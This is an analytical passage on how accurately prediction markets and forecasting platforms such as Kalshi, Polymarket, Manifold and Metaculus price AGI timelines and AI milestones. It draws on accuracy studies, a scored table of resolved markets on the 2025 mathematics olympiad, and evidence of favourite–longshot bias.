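Football may be an unusually easy case, because everyone can find the statistics for free. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sport. AGI is more like those events, because useful information is scarce and takes work to find. But real-money markets only reward that work if traders can win enough money, and the AGI contracts offer little.

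*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), reports the largest experiment comparing markets with scored forecasts. Over two seasons of a forecasting tournament, more than 2,400 people predicted 261 geopolitical events. The experimenters randomly assigned them to a market, which ranked them by their earnings, or to a "prediction poll", in which they stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Some poll participants worked in teams.

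Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the teams' forecasts. But the polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the average further from 50%. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long questions. This is limited evidence about AGI forecasts, because even long questions in this tournament took only months to resolve. The market also used play money, so the experiment is closer to comparing Manifold with Metaculus than Kalshi with Metaculus. Metaculus's community forecast gives more weight to recent forecasts but not to forecasters with better records, so it includes only part of the processing that put the polls ahead.

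A follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), found no significant difference in accuracy between markets and team polls. Who took part mattered more, as small groups of proven forecasters did better than large ordinary crowds under either method. The paper also found that markets using a logarithmic market maker were more accurate than those using an order book, especially on questions with little activity. This is a reason to put less trust in AGI prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, which come from order books with little activity.

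*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* (Bosse, 2023) compared forecasts on 64 questions that appeared on both sites. Metaculus had the better average Brier score, 0.084 against 0.107, and was more accurate on 48 of the questions. Bosse worked for Metaculus and had not chosen the questions at random. Metaculus also usually had far more forecasters, which could explain its lead just as well as a difference in method could.

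In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the US campaign. On PredictIt, which then capped each trader's stake in a contract at $850, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance. The figure was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, where far more money changed hands. The venues listed different contracts, so the ranking does not prove that limits on stakes improve accuracy, but it is evidence against assuming that the venue with the most money has the most accurate prices. The study also found that prices for identical contracts diverged between exchanges.

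None of these studies covers a question that stayed open for close to the five or ten years of an AGI forecast, and a good record on elections doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, even though superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says his own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow. If Metaculus's forecasters share the superforecasters' habits, they could underestimate AI progress too, even though lockup and spreads don't affect them.

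### Combining the venues

Averaging several forecasts often improves accuracy, because errors in different directions cancel out. It also dilutes individual errors, so a Ṁ500 bet that distorts one Manifold market would have only a third of the effect on an average of three venues. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from Goodheart Labs, merges questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one estimated date.

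The average also mixes different events. The forecasts of 35% for an OpenAI announcement before 2029, 29% for AGI on Manifold and 25% on Metaculus average about 30%. If the dashboard's designer replaced the OpenAI figure with the 64% from Kalshi's contract on any company, the average would be about 39%. That difference of about 10 points comes from a choice of contract that has nothing to do with AI, and readers can't see that choice from the average alone.

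The mixed average would move even more strangely once a contract resolved. Suppose a well-known start-up officially announced that it had achieved AGI, and nobody believed it. Kalshi's contract on any company would go to 100%, raising the average from 39% to 51% even though every forecast of AGI itself was unchanged. Removing the contract at that point would lower the average to 27%.

The sources are not independent. Metaculus publishes its forecast, and Manifold's traders can copy it, bet against it, or trade in markets that use its resolution criteria. If three sources give similar forecasts, they may partly reflect a single forecast. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the sources share, so if forecasters everywhere underestimate the pace of progress, adding another venue will not correct the average.

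Listing the questions side by side with their rules is more useful than averaging their prices, because the differences between the prices are informative. Early in 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI about a 25% chance of announcing AGI that year, while Manifold gave AGI itself a 14% chance of arriving. If OpenAI had a 70% chance of announcing AGI that year given that AGI arrived, that would account for 10 of the 25 points. The other 15 would imply about a 17% chance of an announcement if AGI did not arrive. A dashboard that averaged the two prices would have shown roughly 20%, which estimates neither the chance of an announcement nor the chance of AGI.

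## What resolved markets on AI milestones show

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI before 2031, but some markets on nearer AI milestones have resolved. In 2025 traders cut the odds of an AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad shortly before two systems reached the gold-medal standard. Earlier that year they had given OpenAI about a one-in-four chance of announcing AGI by December, and it did not. These results are too few to show whether AGI prices are biased, though the olympiad markets show how much a market's resolution depends on the contract's wording.

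### Eleven markets

The table lists eleven markets on AI abilities and AGI claims that closed by the end of 2025. Each outcome is either on record or clear from the market's rules and later events. The table includes markets with no surviving price, and it includes several markets on the same event because their rules differ. The list is not a random sample. Most of the markets come from Manifold, six concern the mathematics olympiad, and none is a contract on a release date.

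The Brier score is the squared difference between the price and the outcome, so lower is better, and a price of 50% always scores 0.25. A dash means no figure is on record.

| Market | Six months or more before | Two to three months before | Last price | Outcome | Brier score: first, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: AI wins gold at any mathematics olympiad by end of 2025 | 70% (autumn 2024) | – | 45% (by 12 July 2025) | Yes | 0.09, 0.30 |
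| Manifold: AI wins gold at the 2025 olympiad | 77% (January 2025) | 51% (by 24 May) | 44% (by 1 July) | Yes | 0.05, 0.31 |
| Manifold: set of olympiads, mathematics | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Manifold: set of olympiads, informatics | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Manifold: publicly accessible AI wins mathematics gold | – | – | – | No | – |
| Manifold: cash version of the first market | – | – | – | Cancelled | – |
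| Polymarket: AI wins mathematics olympiad in 2025 | – | – | 0.1% | No | 0.00 |
| Manifold: OpenAI says GPT-5 is AGI | – | – | – | No | – |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 27% (early 2025) | – | 0.1% | No | 0.07, 0.00 |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 24% (early 2025) | – | – | No | 0.06 |
| Manifold: AGI before 2026 | 5% (10 April 2025) | 1.1% (1 November) | – | No | 0.00, 0.00 |

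The first two markets count as Yes because the reported results met their rules. Polymarket's olympiad contract counts as No because Yes last traded at a tenth of a cent. The market on AGI before 2026 counts as No because in May 2026 traders saw only a 3% chance of AGI before 2027.

A displayed price does not show how a market resolved. Polymarket's *Chatgpt Markets* page, with charts dated 27 April 2026, lists a 25% chance that an OpenAI model would score at least 60% on FrontierMath and an 8% chance of at least 70%. Both contracts had a deadline of 28 February, so these were probably old prices left on display. The table leaves both contracts out.

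### How the olympiad price rose and fell

The first market began as a bet. In February 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold.

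A Manifold user turned the bet into a market that would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged a success. Traders were much more optimistic than either of them. One trader commented on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he had pushed the price down from 58% to 40%.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a silver-level score of 28 points out of 42, although its systems had taken longer than the contest allows. The price jumped, and a new OpenAI model that could spend longer reasoning helped bring it to about 70% by autumn. It reached 85% around the start of 2025, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. One trader complained on Manifold that people had forgotten the original reason for the jump, DeepMind's AlphaProof system, which "hasn't made any noise since July".

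Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest and required the AI to keep to the human time limits. Its probability fell from 77% in January to 51% by late May and 44% by the start of July. In the spring, traders discussed a study in which leading models scored below 5% on the US olympiad's proofs, and someone replied that Google's newer Gemini 2.5 scored about 25%. According to Manifold, another trader bet Ṁ500 on No in June after hearing the mathematician Terence Tao on a podcast. He took Tao to imply that an AI could not finish in time, and suspected that Tao had inside information.

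In the week before the result, the odds of a gold reportedly fell from about 50% to 26% because no laboratory had said it was trying. That fall was justified only if laboratories were almost three times as likely to stay silent without a gold as with one. But Harmonic, one of the participating AI companies, said the organisers had asked the companies to hold back their results until 28 July, in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Silence in mid-July was therefore much weaker evidence than traders thought.

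OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the olympiad had certified Google's result and that OpenAI had not entered the competition. Three former medallists had graded each of OpenAI's proofs.

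The prices were therefore less accurate just before the contest than they had been in January. That alone doesn't make 44% a mistake, because either system would have missed gold if it had failed one more problem. Greg Burnham, who had published a forecast beforehand, pointed out that the third problem was unusually easy. More than 15% of the human contestants solved it, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years.

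Traders were arguably too pessimistic given what they could have known. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites this result in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) and argues that the problems solved in July were mostly no harder. Two companies also reached the same score with somewhat different methods, which makes a fluke less likely, although both benefited from the easy third problem.

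### What counted as a gold

By the time of the contest, Christiano had written detailed terms for the bet, which Manifold reproduces. The company had to build its AI before the olympiad and leave it unchanged after seeing the problems. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's three problems and received no partial credit. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit, and the company could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano was willing to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

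Yudkowsky had said only that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. This looser test mattered because either man could settle the market by acknowledging a success.

Tao described how a contestant who might miss bronze can reliably win gold if the format changes. For example, a team leader might give the students extra days, rewrite the questions, offer hints, select the best of six answers or quietly withdraw a team that did badly. He declined to comment on any AI result whose company had not disclosed its method in advance.

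Some of his concerns applied to the July results. Google had given its system general advice on approaching olympiad problems, and only OpenAI knew how many attempts it had made. But Christiano's terms allowed choosing among several lines of reasoning, and general advice is far weaker than hints about particular problems. Google's result is the safer basis for resolving the market Yes because the olympiad's graders checked the proofs. If OpenAI alone had reported a gold medal, the decision would have depended more on trusting the company.

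Manifold had already cancelled the cash version of the market in December 2024. A reply in the comments on Manifold said the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market". Traders kept betting mana under the same criteria.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) led to a different dispute. The market required a model that some people outside the laboratory could use before the contest. MathArena, an independent testing project, found that none of the public models came close to gold. Some researchers then used a more elaborate procedure with a public Gemini model and reported much better results. The market's creator refused to count these results because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times.

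He argued that anyone who already knew the answers could steer a model towards them, even unintentionally. He resolved the market to No on 29 July, but offered that if the same models and prompts produced a gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems, he would give Yes bettors twice what they would have won. In a similar Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, a trader argued that new supporting software should disqualify an old model, and admitted that he was "not a disinterested party". That market stood at 12% before the contest.

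### A price of 0.1% after two golds

Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* attracted 929 traders and $1 million, almost three times the total for its 2025 contract on OpenAI announcing AGI. The rules said it would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. Yet months after the two gold-level results, traders were still buying No at 99.9 cents. As a forecast of whether an AI would reach gold level, that price was almost as wrong as possible, with a Brier score of 0.998 on a scale where 1 is the worst.

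It was probably a good forecast of how the contract would resolve. The rules named two competitions as the resolution source, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, and said the contract would resolve Yes if either showed that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish their AI's code before the olympiad began, which neither Google nor OpenAI had done. A trader who read only the first sentence of the rules could have bought Yes on the day of OpenAI's announcement and lost the full amount.

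One Manifold user noticed in the spring that "money markets" put the chance of gold at 30%, while Manifold traders put it at 70%. Someone replied that the money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If the 30% came from this contract, the reply was right, and the gap was due more to the markets' different rules than to any disagreement about AI.

Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* uses the same two sources. In a June 2026 copy, Yes cost 82 cents, although only 99 people had traded, for a total of $6,000. A trader who was 98% sure that an AI would reach gold level, and thought there was an 84% chance that the venue would count it, would have valued the contract at about 82 cents. The buyers may have expected an open system to win or the voters to go by the title, and the price doesn't show which.

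### Do the errors lean one way?

The last olympiad prices were too low given what AI could do, and some longer-range forecasts of the same event were also too pessimistic. Median forecasts quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* put the first AI gold in 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 as of July 2022, 2028 as of July 2023 and 2026 as of July 2024. The first gold came in 2025, so these dates were too late by 18, four, three and one years respectively.

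But the January prices of 77% to 85%, if anything, leaned toward overestimating capability, since a fair price for an uncertain event should be below 100%. Traders who had followed AI progress closely were confident six months ahead, then lost confidence because of weak test results and a lack of news. That record doesn't simply show that traders underestimate capability. Todd's comparison of forecasters, which covered more events, is better evidence that people tend to underestimate AI progress.

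The early 2025 prices of 24% and 27% for announcements look too high in hindsight. Lockup could account for about three points of each, and the lack of an announcement was only 1.2 times as likely if the true chance was 10% as if it was 25%. The olympiad result was about 1.8 times as likely if the true chance was 80% as if it was 45%. Together, the two results provide only about one bit of evidence that traders are too pessimistic about capability and too optimistic about announcements, roughly the same amount as in Christiano's bet.

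Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved to No on 8 August 2025, but it adds little because only 16 people traded in it. Its rules counted "statements from key executives" made when the model came out. In a market with the same rules for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman's answer at the launch would have given Yes bettors a strong case.

The evidence on release dates is even thinner. The GPT-5 market's description mentioned a projected release in late 2025 or early 2026, but the model was out by early August. This is only one example, and the projection was not a market price. By contrast, OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model with the olympiad model's level of mathematical ability for several months. One trader in the market on publicly accessible models had sold his Yes contracts on similar reasoning, expecting a laboratory to need a few months to prepare such a system for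 release. He was right to distinguish between when a system has an ability and when the public can use it.

### What large samples show about cheap contracts

Studies of whole exchanges avoid small samples by including thousands of markets on other subjects. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's start in 2021 to April 2025. They included contracts that had been open for at least a day, had at least $1,000 in trading and ended with a spread of no more than 20 cents. For each contract they took the closing price and, where available, one price a day for up to ten days before. They compared these prices with how often the events happened.

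Prices predicted outcomes fairly well and became more accurate as markets neared their close, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias. A small error in probability can cause a large loss on a cheap contract. If a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, its price is only two cents too high, but buyers lose 40% on average.

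The study's main regression estimates the size of the error. For a Yes price of *P* cents, the event happened more often than the price implied by about

0.034*P* − 1.74

percentage points. A contract at 12 cents, like Polymarket's on OpenAI in June 2026, would then have a true chance of about 10.7%. One at 62 cents would be off by less than half a point. These corrections are much smaller than the headline loss of 60% might suggest, and smaller than most of the other uncertainties in an AGI price.

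Because the prices come from the last ten days of trading, lockup cannot explain much of the bias. Bürgi and colleagues propose a model in which traders disagree and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the model, traders with the strongest beliefs accept other people's offers instead of posting their own and waiting. People who accepted offers lost 31% on the average contract, while those who posted them lost about 10%. Both groups can show an average loss because these averages give a $5 purchase the same weight as a $5,000 one, even though gains and losses before fees must cancel out across all the money staked.

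Traders overpaid for unlikely events in busy markets as well as quiet ones. More trading in AGI contracts would narrow the spreads, but it might not remove this bias. The bias looked weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, perhaps because traders had become more experienced.

A larger but less detailed analysis, jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, found a smaller bias in 72.1 million Kalshi trades, worth $18.26 billion, between 2021 and 2025. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so their buyers lost about 16%. People who accepted offers lost 1.12%. The bias is probably smaller than in the other study mainly because counting trades gives heavily traded contracts more weight. The paper attributes the losses to a preference for betting on Yes, and calculates that a Yes contract bought at 1 cent loses 41% on average. The same preference could affect AGI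 contracts, where Yes is the more exciting side.

Le's study of both exchanges found a broadly similar tendency for prices on Polymarket to sit too close to 50%. AI accounts for very little of an exchange's trading, so an exchange can be well calibrated overall and still misprice AI contracts. Bürgi and colleagues report that their findings hold when they exclude the category that contains sports, but none of their categories is specific to AI.

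### How far the record reaches

It would take about 150 independent AI markets, all priced at 30%, to reliably detect that the true chance was only 20%. With twenty markets, about six events should happen if the prices were right, and about four if the true chance was 20%, give or take two in each case. Five events would fit both, and even four would be only 1.7 times as likely at 20% as at 30%.

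AI milestones are correlated. A breakthrough in reasoning could raise scores in mathematics, programming and science within a few months, while a shortage of chips could delay progress in all three. If the outcomes of the twenty markets had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the expected number would still be six, give or take five. The twenty markets would then provide about as much evidence on calibration as three independent ones. The table above has the same weakness, because its eleven rows cover only about three separate developments: the mathematics olympiad, the informatics olympiad, and whether AGI arrived or OpenAI claimed it in 2025.

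A small error in one-year prices can also become a large one over five years. Suppose traders think AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, when the true chance is 10%. Their one-year price is 3 points too low, and detecting that error reliably would take more than 600 independent one-year markets. Their five-year price would be 30%, when the true chance is 41%.

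Testing five-year prices directly would be very slow. Five-year contracts listed in 2026 and 2027 share four years, so one surprise could make both wrong. Observing 20 five-year periods that don't overlap would take a century.

A resolved milestone can be evidence about AGI itself, even if it is weak evidence of how accurate AGI markets are. In 2022 Christiano wrote that an AI winning olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. He planned a smaller change if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, and neither of the systems that won gold in 2025 solved the sixth problem. Epoch AI concluded that little could be learned from the golds that earlier results hadn't already shown. A trader who had already accounted for those results had less reason to raise her estimate of AGI in July, even though the olympiad market had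 gone from about 26% to near certainty.
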